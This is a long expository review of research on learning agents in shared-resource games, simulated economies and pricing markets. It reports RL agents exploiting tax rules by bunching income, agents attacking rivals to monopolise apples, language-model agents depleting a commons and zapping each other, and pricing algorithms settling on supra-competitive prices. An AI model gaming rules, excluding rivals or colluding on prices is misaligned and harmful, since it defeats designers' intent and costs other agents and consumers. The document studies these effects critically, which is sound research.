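To see how long such a lead lasted, the researchers picked the agent that had earned the most during the first 1,000 episodes and followed its reward through the rest of training. This choice guarantees an early lead, even if the agent was merely lucky, so the useful evidence is how long the lead lasted on each map. On the two maps where exclusion was hard, the early winner had no lasting advantage. On the plain single-entrance map, it stayed ahead for a long time before the others caught up. It stayed ahead until the end of training only on the map with the richer region.

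This is likely because a latecomer on the plain map can seize another region as good as the leader's. On the unequal map, the leader holds the best region, so a rival that has learned to guard a doorway must either settle for a poorer one or dislodge an agent with much more practice at guarding. A lasting monopoly therefore required a means of exclusion, an entrance narrow enough to defend, and a resource that rivals could not match elsewhere.

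### Who gains from tagging

With twelve players, the four-payoff table from the Prisoner's Dilemma no longer works, because an agent's payoff depends on how many others choose each option. Perolat and colleagues instead used a diagram devised by the economist Thomas Schelling. They reduced each agent's choice to two policies, one that uses the beam (taggers) and one that does not (non-taggers). They simulated every possible mixture of the two and plotted the average return of taggers, non-taggers and the whole group against the number of non-taggers.

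After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers at every mixture of the two. An agent therefore does better by tagging, whatever the others do, and the only Nash equilibrium is for all of them to tag. As in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the group collects less at this equilibrium than it could. Its average return was highest with seven non-taggers, so the group does best when some agents tag and others don't. Presumably the group overharvests when there are too few taggers, and agents spend too much time out of play when there are too many.

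The diagram also shows how one agent's choice affects the others. After 500 episodes, when the agents had barely begun to learn, any agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered the returns of everyone else, including the taggers. After 3,000 episodes, when there were more than five non-taggers, an additional one raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the other non-taggers. This is plausibly because each new non-tagger leaves the agents that hold territory with fewer armed rivals and adds competition on the unguarded land.

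These results make it awkward to treat tagging as defection, as Leibo and colleagues did in Gathering. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) counts picking the last apples in Harvest as defection, but counts zapping only when the target has not been defecting. Agents can use the same beam to secure apples for themselves or to stop others from overharvesting, and a count of shots does not distinguish these uses.

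### Changing what the agents are rewarded for

If reward for apples alone leads either to collapse or to fighting, an obvious remedy is to change the reward. An early attempt came from DeepMind. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added a dislike of unequal outcomes, borrowed from behavioural economics. In groups of five, agent i learned from

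uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/4) Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (β/4) Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is its reward from the game, e is a running total of each agent's recent rewards in which older ones fade, and both sums run over the other four agents. The α term is a penalty for earning less than others, which the researchers liken to envy. The β term is a penalty for earning more, which they liken to guilt. Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

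Their version of Harvest replaced the time-out beam with a fine, which took 1 point from the agent that fired it and 50 from the target. Suppose a rival's running total is 2 points above an envious agent's. The gap lowers the envious agent's reward by 5/4 × 2 = 2.5 points at every step. Fining the rival takes 1 point from the envious agent and removes the gap. The rival learns that overpicking brings fines. One envious agent among five was enough to keep the orchard productive. Guilt helped only a little in Harvest, even when all five agents had it.

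The envy signal stopped helping when the researchers delayed it. Overpicking hurts an agent only much later, when the apples have gone, and learners have trouble connecting the two. Envy arises while the rival is picking, so agents punish overpicking as it happens. Envy gave agents a reason to attack overharvesters rather than making them gentler, and Hughes and colleagues report that fines consumed huge amounts of what the group collected, an outcome they call grossly inefficient.

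Another remedy is to share the reward. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of nine social-dilemma games that run on graphics processors, which makes training at least 50 times faster than with an earlier suite. Three of the games are seven-agent versions of Harvest. One is open, one has two rooms with a single entrance each, and one has two rooms with two entrances each, so defending a room takes two agents. The main learning algorithm, independent PPO, adjusts each agent's policy directly, in small steps. The researchers varied how much of each agent's reward went to the others. In the table, 0.5 means that an agent gets half as much reward from an apple another agent picks as from one it picks itself. The last row, calculated from the exchange formula, gives the share of its own apples' value that an agent keeps.

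| Value of another's apple | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open: mean return | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| One entrance per room: mean return | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Two entrances per room: mean return | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Share an agent keeps | 100% | 40% | 25% | 18% | 14% |

On the open map, agents that gave away 60 per cent of the value of their apples did hardly better than wholly selfish ones, and the orchard recovered only when they shared much more. Walls reduced the amount of sharing required, which Guo and colleagues attribute to restraint being harder in an undivided space. The payoff diagrams also show that in the open game, one selfish agent among cooperators severely damaged everyone's returns because it took the last apple of each patch. With separate rooms, that much damage required more than one selfish agent, since a single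 one that had emptied one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

Selfish PPO agents did not learn to use the rooms as the 2017 agents had. Their returns were about the same on all three maps, and on average they left only one or two apples standing, compared with 18 to 24 for agents that shared reward fully. SocialJax measures apples left on the map but does not report zaps, so it is unclear whether the selfish agents fought over the rooms and failed to hold them or never tried. A depleted patch also recovers more slowly than in the 2017 game. With one apple left on the plus-shaped patch, the next would take 250 steps to appear on average, compared with 25 under the 2017 rule, so agents have far less time to learn the value of guarding a patch before it dies.

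A group can leave more apples unpicked and still do worse. Agents trained to care only about others' rewards left up to 38 apples on the map, more than agents trained on a common reward, but they sometimes avoided picking so that others could eat, and the group collected less. On the open map, their return was about 255, compared with 420 for agents trained on a common reward.

Wu addressed the collapse in the ten-agent experiment by adding reputation. Each agent rates the agents it can see. It lowers an agent's rating for eating one of the last two apples in view, standing where no apples are left, or firing at an agent with a good reputation, and raises it for leaving one of the last two apples uneaten. Firing at an agent with a bad reputation carries no penalty. At each step, an agent's reward is the apples it eats plus its own reputation, a number between −1 and 1.

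All the versions with reputation raised the average return above 110, more than double the level without it, and all were more peaceful. When agents shared opinions with the entire population, returns were highest but equality was lowest. In that version, beams hit agents with bad reputations most consistently, and Wu suggests that repeated time-outs may have kept those agents from restoring their standing. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the gain in returns and avoided the low equality.

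Reputation has a very large weight in this reward. In the early runs, agents collected their apples at around step 480 on average, so episodes last at least several hundred steps. A perfect reputation is therefore worth several hundred points, compared with about 110 from apples, and the agents are mostly learning to satisfy rules the designer wrote. Wu also assumes that agents report their opinions truthfully, but a self-interested agent would have reason to spread bad opinions of its competitors.

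### Language models in the orchard

Researchers have recently put language models into the same game. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of five agents for five trials of up to 400 steps each, on three randomly drawn maps per model. The models' weights stayed fixed, but each agent kept notes from one trial to the next. The instructions explained how apples regrow and told each agent that only its own points counted. They did not give the point values for apples of each colour and ripeness, so agents had to learn these by eating. Zapping a rival sent it back to a starting point and kept it out for 12 steps, and the instructions stated that nobody gains or loses points from a zap.

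All eight models exhausted the orchard in every trial. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest, kept it alive much longer than the others and earned 13.5 points per agent, against 8.3 to 10.2 for the other seven. But after the second trial their orchards died sooner, because nearly all the agents had noted that leaving apples was pointless when others took them. When the researchers placed one Claude agent among four other models, its return fell to their level, and the mixed team emptied the orchard as fast as teams of the other models. These agents reached that point in a few trials by reasoning about what their rivals were doing, while the Q-learners of 2017 took hundreds of episodes.

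The language models did not hold territory either, although they had the beam. In one mixed game, the Claude agent identified the rival that was stripping the patches and wrote that "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it." A zap removed an agent for 12 steps, about half as long as in the 2017 game, and nothing in the report suggests that any agent fired steadily enough to guard a patch. The agents did attack each other. In an example game that Guo and colleagues print, played by five copies of GPT-6 Sol, two copies had zapped a third a total of three times by step 40. The paper does not give the overall number of zaps, so it is unknown how often agents attacked each other or whether the attackers benefited.

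## Simulated economies with trade, taxes and rival firms

In the apple games, a rival only takes food, so an agent loses nothing by removing it. In an economy with trade, a rival may also be a supplier or customer, and an agent that drives it away loses that trade.

### Houses that could serve as walls

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small trading economy to test tax policies in *The AI Economist*. They revised the game in a 2021 paper, also titled *The AI Economist*, and named it Gather-Trade-Build. Four agents, or ten in some later versions, gather wood and stone on a grid. An agent can turn one unit of each into a house, which earns it between about 11 and 22 coins depending on its building skill. Agents can also trade wood and stone on an open market by posting offers to buy or sell at prices from 0 to 10 coins.

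Agents cannot walk through each other's houses, so an agent could close off a forest with a row of houses and earn coins for each one it built.

The reward is not money alone. At every step an agent receives the change in

u = (C^0.77 − 1) / 0.77 − L

where C is the number of coins it holds and L is all the labour it has done so far. Doubling an agent's coins raises the money part of this score by only about 70 per cent. In the 2021 version, each move and each unit gathered costs 0.21 of labour, a trade costs 0.05 and a house costs 2.1.

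With these numbers, agents gain by specializing. Suppose two agents have 100 coins each, and wood and stone sell for 5 coins apiece (an invented price). The first earns 11.3 coins per house and already holds one unit of each material. If it builds, it gains 3.9 in utility from the coins and loses 2.1 to labour, for a net gain of 1.8. If it sells both units instead, it nets 3.3. The second agent earns 22.2 coins per house, so it can buy the two units for 10 coins, build, and still come out about 2.0 ahead. The trained agents divided the work in this way, with the less skilled builders gathering and selling materials and the most skilled agent buying them to build.

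Without taxes, the agents' incomes were very unequal. This free market gave the highest total income and the least equality of all the tax systems the researchers tried. The inequality came from differences in skill and starting position, so an unequal outcome in a simulated economy does not by itself show that any agent attacked or excluded a rival. In the 2020 experiments, a tax schedule the researchers trained by reinforcement learning raised equality by 47 per cent over the free market and reduced total income by 11 per cent.

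High-earning agents also learned to avoid tax by bunching their income into some of an episode's ten tax years and earning little in the others. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10 per cent on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in tax. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays 50. Bunching saves tax only when the rate falls as income rises. With the two rates swapped, the steady earner would pay 20 and the buncher 50. Zheng and colleagues saw no such behaviour under a schedule modelled on United States federal income tax, where rates rise with income. The agents had no instruction to avoid tax and no concept of it, but they learned to exploit a gap between what the rules taxed and what the designers intended.

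The 2020 paper states that the agents did not learn to use their houses to block others. The researchers' explanation is that agents can profit from trading and would waste time building houses to close off an area. The 2021 paper gives three examples of behaviour that emerged from learning, none of which is blocking.

Some people playing the same game did block others, cutting them off from wood and stone or trapping them in corners. The researchers recruited players in the United States, put them in groups of four and paid them a bonus that rose with their score. They switched off trading for these games because none of the trading screens they tried was easy enough to use, and they made walking and gathering free. They suggest that the missing market partly explains the blocking. This is plausible, since a player who cannot buy from a neighbour has no trade to lose by shutting that neighbour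 out. But it remains a guess, because the people and the agents differed in many other ways. A proper test would put trained agents in the game without a market.

### What trade required

In Gather-Trade-Build all the agents share one neural network. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this prevents any agent from learning something before its competitors do. That kind of head start had produced the monopolies in the commons game with walls. Johanson's team therefore trained 16 separate agents, each on its own experience.

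Their game, Fruit Market, has ten players at a time, five Apple Farmers and five Banana Farmers. An Apple Farmer standing at a ripe apple tree always harvests two apples at once. At a banana tree it has a 5 per cent chance per step of getting two bananas, so it waits 20 steps on average. Yet it earns 8 points for eating a banana and only 1 for an apple. Banana Farmers have the opposite skills and tastes. An Apple Farmer that eats its two apples earns 2 points, while one that swaps them for two bananas and eats those earns 16.

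Although agents had much to gain from trade, they learned it quickly only under particular conditions. The most surprising of these was hunger. An agent that had eaten nothing for 30 steps lost a point per step until it ate, and when the researchers removed this penalty, the agents almost never traded. Apple Farmers then spent most of their effort slowly growing bananas for themselves, and agents ate fruit as soon as they had it, so they seldom had any left to trade and had little chance to learn what an offer did. Hunger gave them a reason to grow the fruit they were good at growing and to carry a few spare. Trade also appeared without hunger, though later, if the researchers made it impossible for farmers to grow the other fruit.

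Trade also depended on an automatic exchange. Each agent could post an offer, such as two apples for three bananas, and the program swapped the goods in a single step as soon as two nearby agents had posted compatible offers. In separate runs, the researchers replaced the offers with simpler actions for dropping a fruit on the ground or giving one to a neighbour. The agents tried these actions briefly, then stopped using them.

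Swapping by hand is harder because the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, with both greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). Each farmer holds one fruit, worth 1 to itself and 8 to the other. If both hand theirs over, each gets 8 (R). If neither does, each gets 1 (P). A farmer that takes the other's fruit and keeps its own gets 9 (T) and leaves the other with 0 (S). The automatic swap removes the option of taking without giving, a protection that property law and custom give to real traders. Johanson and colleagues say that they set aside the question of how such protection could arise, and that they could not have made progress with current agents otherwise.

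The learning method also mattered. With an older algorithm used in earlier social-dilemma studies, half of the 16 agents never scored above −970, the score for standing still and starving throughout the episode. Trade does not seem to come naturally to agents that learn from reward. In Gathering, one agent could discover the use of the beam on its own, while a swap needs two agents with the right goods to be in the same place and both try the right action.

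Fruit Market also has inventories, which neither of the 2017 games had, so agents could stockpile. The farmers kept a few spare fruit to eat when hungry and to sell. This was saving rather than hoarding, because it did not leave other agents without fruit.

### Price differences and merchants

To test whether prices would vary by region, the researchers drew a map with mostly apples on the left, mostly bananas on the right and a mix in the middle. When agents could walk freely, a single price emerged of one apple for one banana. When thin walls stopped agents from crossing but let them trade through the wall, apples became cheap on the left, at close to three for two bananas, and expensive on the right, at two for three bananas. When the walls were too thick to trade across, prices reached the extremes that the rules allowed, with three apples for one banana on one side and one apple for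 three bananas on the other.

The thick walls reduced the total reward but benefited some agents. A Banana Farmer in the apple region earned much more when nobody could bring in bananas from outside, because it faced little competition and could charge a high price. The farmers who grew the common fruit earned less. The researchers put up these walls, but the result shows who would gain if agents could build them, as they can in Gather-Trade-Build.

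Agents in the middle region earned the most when the walls were thin, because only they could trade with both sides. This advantage was large enough that when the researchers removed three quarters of the trees in the middle, the average reward there fell from 1,797 to 973, still more than half its original level.

At that level of scarcity, some of these agents became merchants. An Apple Farmer in the middle could buy three apples for one banana on the left and sell apples on the right at two for three bananas, turning one banana into four and a half, not counting the effort of walking between the walls. Two of the four Apple Farmers and two of the four Banana Farmers in the middle worked as merchants for much of the training, buying around half of the fruit they specialized in. The Apple Farmers who did so earned 22 per cent more than neighbours who mainly sold what they grew, and the Banana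 Farmers 32 per cent more. No merchants appeared where the middle region kept half or more of its trees, presumably because growing fruit was easy enough.

Scarcity led agents in Gathering to shoot each other, but in Fruit Market it led them to carry goods to players who wanted them more. The difference arises largely because Fruit Market players can move, eat and post offers but have no beam to fire. Merchants hold fruit they don't intend to eat, but they profit only by selling it. They also profit from the walls between the two outer regions, and would lose part of their income if players in those regions could trade directly.

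### Firms that learn to set prices

Trade in fruit is a poor model of companies, which set prices against rivals and can go bankrupt. *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024) adds learning firms to an existing simulation of a national economy with 1,000 workers, a bank, 20 firms that make machinery and 100 that make consumer goods. Between 1 and 20 of the consumer-goods firms learn by trial and error, and the others follow a fixed rule. A rule-following firm raises its price if it sold out while charging less than the average, and cuts it if it had goods left over while charging more than the average. Otherwise it keeps its price and adjusts its output.

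Shoppers visit a few firms at random, buy from the cheapest first and move on to the next cheapest if they still have money. The researchers varied the number of firms each shopper visits from two to ten and used it as a measure of competition. Unsold goods perish at the end of each step, so no firm can build up a stock.

A learning firm uses Q-learning, the method used in the 2017 games. It sees only how its price compares with the market average and how its output compares with demand, so it can store its estimates in a table instead of a neural network. At every step it chooses percentage changes to its price and planned output. Its reward is its inflation-adjusted profit, or −100 if it goes bankrupt. The discount factor is 0.95, so a profit 20 steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

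With these rules the learners found three ways to make money.

| Strategy | Conditions in which it arose | Price | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | One learner, shoppers compare two firms | Far above the market | Very low |
| Dumping | One or two learners, shoppers compare five firms | Just below the market | High |
| Perfect competition | Three or more learners with a common table, shoppers compare five firms | About the market price | Moderate |

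The first strategy depends on shoppers having few alternatives. If a shopper visits only two firms and the cheaper one has sold out, the more expensive one can charge whatever it wants. A firm that produces very little has low costs and needs only a few such customers. If shoppers visit five firms, the most expensive one gets customers only after the other four have sold out.

Undercutting takes over as shoppers compare more firms because the cheapest firm then wins more customers. If 1,000 shoppers each visit a set number of the 100 firms at random, the average firm is the first choice of 10 shoppers. The cheapest firm is the first choice of everyone who visits it, which is about 20 shoppers if each visits two firms, 50 if each visits five and 100 if each visits ten. In the simulation, a single learner switched abruptly to undercutting at around three visits per shopper, though the paper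 places three visits on both sides of the change. Beyond that point, it kept its price slightly below its competitors' and sold far more than they did.

### More learners, and separate policies

The researchers then raised the number of learners, with each shopper visiting five firms. At first all the learners updated one shared table of estimates, so they followed the same policy. One or two learners still undercut the market. With three or more, the shared policy changed to moderate output at the going price, and the learners' average profit dropped sharply. Brusatin and colleagues call this strategy perfect competition because the firms accept the market price and cannot move it, but admit that they are stretching the term. They attribute the strategy to fierce competition among the learning firms.

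When each learner had its own table, three learners all kept undercutting the market and earned much higher profits than three that shared a table. With four or more, they split into groups, some undercutting and others selling at the market price. With 15 or more, a third group sold small amounts at high prices. Learners with separate tables earned more in total at every group size. A strategy that would fail if all 20 firms used it can still be profitable for five, and separate tables let each firm switch to a strategy that isn't overcrowded.

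This casts some doubt on the explanation for the drop in profit. The economy with three learners was the same in both experiments, and in one of them all three undercut the market profitably, so three learners were not too many for that strategy. The shared table is the more likely cause, because it makes firms in the same position choose the same price, which prevents them from undercutting each other.

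The researchers attribute the success of the three separate learners to "subtle tacit coordination", meaning that the firms avoided competing with one another without communicating. They do not test this, and the learners may rarely have competed for the same shoppers. If a shopper visits one of three learning firms and four others at random, the chance that another learner is among those four is about 8 per cent, compared with about 58 per cent when there are 20 learners. The three learners were mostly taking customers from the 97 firms that followed a rule. Coordination between rivals matters more where there are only two or three sellers, the usual setting for research on collusive pricing.

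Adding any number of learning firms raised total output above that of the original model. Undercutting made output less stable from step to step, which Brusatin and colleagues attribute to more frequent bankruptcies among the rule-following firms. When all the learners sold at the market price, output was steadier than in the original model. Customers of the undercutting firms paid less than they would have elsewhere, so the harm from undercutting fell on competitors and on the stability of output.

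### Price cuts and the tagging beam

Brusatin and colleagues define dumping as cutting prices below the market "to eliminate competition" while producing as much as possible. This resembles predatory pricing, in which a seller sells at a loss until its rivals leave, then raises its price to recover the money. The seller gives up income now for sole access later, as an agent does when it tags a rival in the apple-gathering game.

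An example with invented numbers illustrates the parallel. Suppose two sellers each earn 4 per step in a shared market, and either would earn 10 alone. One starts a price war that drives the other out after 10 steps. During the war it loses 2 per step instead of earning 4, so it gives up 60 in total. Alone in the market, it earns 6 more per step than before and recovers the 60 in another 10 steps. With the discount factor of 0.95 that the learning firms used, breaking even takes about 22 steps after the war.

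Whether the price war is profitable depends on how long the rival is gone, as with an attack in Gathering. In a market, that time depends on how soon a new seller can enter. If one can enter after only 10 steps, the price war in the example loses money once future income is discounted.

In the simulated economy, a learning firm that undercut its competitors kept its price just below theirs and earned a higher profit. Brusatin and colleagues do not report that such firms sold below cost or raised prices after rivals had failed. The firm profited from higher sales volume while it was undercutting, so it would have had reason to undercut even if no rival had gone bankrupt. It is closer to an agent in Gathering that picks apples faster than to one that fires at rivals. The learner's reward contains nothing for eliminating competitors, so the phrase "to eliminate competition" should be read as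 describing an effect of the strategy rather than its aim.

Even the effect is hard to measure from the results. In the simulation, the sales of a sample rule-following firm sometimes fall to zero, a sign of bankruptcy, and then slowly recover. The main evidence that firms fail more often is that total output swings more widely. The undercutting firm also gains little from any one failure. If one of 100 firms disappears, the others' average market share rises from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent. Similarly, an agent that attacks one rival in a crowd of apple-pickers gains little from removing it.

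Several of the rules also make true predatory pricing difficult to learn. The firm cannot see from its two numbers that a particular rival has left, so it cannot easily learn to raise its price at that moment. The bankruptcy penalty discourages any strategy that begins with heavy losses, and the firm has no rich parent company to cover them. It competes with 99 others, most of which adjust to the market by a simple rule and never plan a response. Predatory pricing would work better against one or two identifiable rivals whose prices the firm could see.

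The simulation leaves out other things that affect real price wars. Bankrupt firms recover after a time, but no new firms enter the market in response to high prices. Shoppers have no loyalty and choose among the firms they visit by price alone. Firms cannot buy a weakened competitor, sign an exclusive contract with its supplier or borrow from a patient investor.

The simulation has no competition law either. Many countries prohibit a dominant firm from selling at a loss to drive out its rivals, and a fine would make this less profitable. Ignoring discounting, the seller in the example would end 120 ahead if it remained the only seller for 30 steps. If it had a one in four chance of being caught, the fine would need to exceed 480 for the price war to lose money on average. An agent that learns only from reward would account for fines only if they occurred in its training. Because it learns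 by trial, it might have to break the law several times before it learned to stop.

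## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Each learning firm in the simulated national economy competed with 99 others and could not tell which of them had cut its price. A petrol station or an online shop often has only one or two close rivals and can look up their prices at any time. In simulations of small markets like these, learning sellers often stop competing on price. This research is also the closest to real commerce, because software already sets many prices. In a 2015 sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing.

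### Two sellers and fifteen prices

That figure comes from earlier work cited by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the study that started most of the current debate. They had two Q-learning sellers set prices in the same simulated market, over and over. Each unit costs a seller 1 to supply. The competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which would earn the two sellers the most in total, is about 1.93. In every period both choose at the same time from 15 evenly spaced prices, which run from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Seller 1 then sells

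q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. A seller that raises its price therefore loses some of its customers, but not all. At the competitive price each seller earns about 0.223 per period, and at the monopoly price about 0.337.

Each seller bases its price only on the two prices from the previous period. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations with 15 possible prices in each, so its table holds 3,375 estimates. The reward is profit, with a discount factor of 0.95. The sellers choose prices at random at first, and the share of random choices then falls towards zero. They cannot communicate, and they start with no knowledge of the market.

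Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome with a profit index:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller after learning, π_N is the profit at the competitive price, and π_M is the profit at the monopoly price. The index is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they price like a single monopolist. A profit of 0.28 gives an index of about 0.5.

The index was between 0.7 and 0.9 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. For the combination the researchers studied most closely, it averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions, which means a profit of about 0.32 per period, 44 per cent above the competitive level. The sellers settled on one common price in 28 per cent of sessions, and in another 37 per cent each kept to a different price. In the rest, prices moved in a cycle.

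The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. It fell below 0.6 when an additional seller randomly entered and left the market. Unequal costs reduced it less, and it was still 0.71 when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's.

When the sellers were less patient, with a discount factor of 0.35, the index dropped to 0.16, and the coarse price grid alone can account for about 0.12 of that. Patient agents attacked more in the apple-gathering game, but in the pricing game the rival sees a price cut and can respond in the next period, so a patient seller has more to lose by starting a price war.

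### What follows a price cut

High prices alone do not show that sellers are colluding, because the sellers may not have learned that a lower price would earn more. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until the sellers had finished learning, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both continue as usual.

The other seller cut its price in the next period, and the seller that had been forced to cut first kept its own price low too. Both then raised their prices back to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut lost money overall.

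The demand formula shows why undercutting does not pay. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78, one of the more common outcomes, and earn 0.323 each. A seller that cuts its price to about 1.60 earns 0.355, a gain of 0.032. In the next period, its rival typically charges about 1.54. If both charge 1.54, each earns 0.250, which is 0.073 less than before the cut. This one-period loss is more than twice the gain, and recovery takes several periods.

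Calvano and colleagues interpret this as a punishment that keeps prices high. They note that after a small cut, both sellers lower their prices below the level of that cut before raising them again. A system merely drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first.

### Punishment, or a reaction to any unfamiliar price

Six years later, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers, switched learning off and examined the finished policies. They confirmed that prices end up well above the competitive level and that a forced price cut produces the same dip and recovery. They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which benefits its rival. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival lowered its price, from about 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, and both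 prices then recovered as they do after a forced cut.

The recovery follows from how the finished policies work. Once learning stops, the two sellers' last prices completely determine their next ones. There are only 225 possible pairs of prices, so the sequence has to repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers, every possible starting point led to the same constant prices or the same cycle, so prices would return there after any disturbance. Even sellers with random numbers in their tables returned to their earlier prices 70 per cent of the time, although they took 14 periods on average, compared with 5 for the trained sellers.

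Calvano and colleagues note that, averaged over sessions, the sellers' policies away from the settled prices are almost flat and fairly competitive. This weakens the argument from small cuts, because if a seller responds to nearly any unfamiliar pair of prices with a low price, prices will dip deeply after a tiny rise as well as after a tiny cut.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a rule that reacts to every unfamiliar price could still deter price cuts, so they also tested whether the sellers behave as if cuts were costly. They matched each seller with a scripted opponent that starts at a cooperative price and switches permanently to the competitive price as soon as anyone undercuts it. Of 2,048 trained sellers, 1,577 undercut this opponent within four periods and never went back to cooperating. If these sellers had learned that undercutting their old partner was costly, they did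 not apply that lesson to a new opponent that would punish them much more severely.

They found that a one-period price cut against the old partner was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, in line with the 2020 result. But a seller that knew its partner's policy exactly, and could plan any sequence of prices against it, would have raised its profit by 17.5 per cent on average. This is presumably because the learned responses to unfamiliar prices are haphazard, so a planner can look for pairs of prices at which the partner keeps charging a lot while being undercut.

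Calvano and colleagues had concluded almost the opposite, seeing very little scope for anyone to exploit the sellers. In about half of their sessions each seller was playing a best response to the other, and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation covers a single departure from a seller's usual policy, while theirs covers a whole plan. Differences in training explain only part of the gap, because planning still gained 10.4 per cent in five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule.

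On balance, the audit's account of what the sellers learned is more convincing. Nobody disputes that a one-off price cut lowers the profit of the seller that makes it. But calling this enforcement suggests that each seller has a rule for disciplining competitors, which it should be able to use on more than one of them. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from separate training runs, a price-based index similar to Δ fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had run a similar test in which the sellers kept learning. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. A new competitor would therefore disrupt the high prices, but perhaps only temporarily.

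The audit covers only sellers that store their estimates in a table, and mostly on a coarse price grid. When the researchers increased the grid from 15 prices to 200 without training the sellers longer, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Part of that fall may be because the sellers had less practice with each price.

### High prices without any threat

If punishment isn't keeping prices high, the reason may be that sellers have learned too little about the alternatives. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that this can happen.

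Suppose, with invented numbers, that two sellers each earn 3 per period when both charge a high price, and that a seller that undercuts earns 4 for one period. Each seller is a Q-learner whose estimates all start at zero, and it revises its estimate for a price only when it charges that price. If both happen to charge the high price throughout the experimental phase, then with a discount factor of 0.95 the estimate for that price climbs towards 3 / (1 − 0.95) = 60, while the estimate for undercutting stays at zero. When experimentation ends, each seller keeps charging the price with the highest estimate, so neither finds out what undercutting would earn.

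The same accident can lock in the competitive price, since the argument doesn't depend on the price being high. Chica and colleagues derive their lower bound on the probability from this one sequence of events. With 15 equally likely prices, the chance that both sellers start by picking one particular price is 1 in 225, so the proof shows that lock-in is possible, but not that it is common. Chica and colleagues also find conditions under which the finished tables contain punishment strategies, so incomplete learning is only one route to high prices.

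In the 2020 experiment, random choice alone led the sellers to try every price in every situation about 20 times on average. But much of this experimentation came while the rival was also pricing at random and so did not retaliate. The sellers rarely experimented once the rival's pricing had stabilized, so their estimates of the profit from undercutting were out of date.

One would expect prices to fall if a seller learned what it would have earned at the prices it did not charge. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, a 2026 survey, describes a comparison using Q-learners without memory. Prices were competitive when the learners received this full feedback and higher when they received feedback only on the price they charged. In the invented example, a seller told every period that undercutting would have earned 4 would soon try it.

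Real sellers seldom have that information. They have to estimate how many customers they would gain or lose, and errors in these estimates can raise prices. Suppose two shops raise their prices at about the same time. Neither loses many customers to the other, so software that ignores the rival's price will underestimate how much customers care about price and recommend another increase. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple systems, which estimate demand and then choose the most profitable price, can push prices above the competitive level without any learned threat.

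This is a problem for regulators because antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes, and these sellers have not made one. A regulator that looked for retaliation instead would miss sellers whose prices are high because of poor estimates, though their customers pay just as much.

### Training time and newer algorithms

For settings in the middle of the range, the sellers in the 2020 study took about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if a period is one hour. Prices start to rise well before the sellers finish learning, but the delay has long been the main reason for doubting that the result applies to real markets.

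Q-learning with a table is slow because it updates one cell at a time, so a seller that tries a price of 1.51 learns nothing about charging 1.54. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, whose neural networks estimate the value of any price on a continuous scale, so one observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices. In the same kind of two-seller market, these sellers could settle on high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices change hourly.

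Frick's sellers deterred price cuts less reliably than the table-based sellers did. In 36 per cent of Frick's tests, the rival's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In most of the others, the cut raised profit, but typically by only a few hundredths of a per cent. The table-based sellers passed the same one-period test but were still vulnerable to a planned attack, so the 36 per cent may overstate how well defended the high prices are. Frick also uses the same simple market, with constant costs, unlimited capacity and no new entrants.

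In *By Fair Means or Foul*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024) also used neural networks, training groups of three and five sellers with two common deep-learning methods. Prices rose above the competitive level in all their settings, even when each seller could see only its own price. On average, prices exceeded the monopoly price, which is a reason to doubt that the sellers had learned to collude, because colluding sellers would have no reason to charge more than a monopolist.

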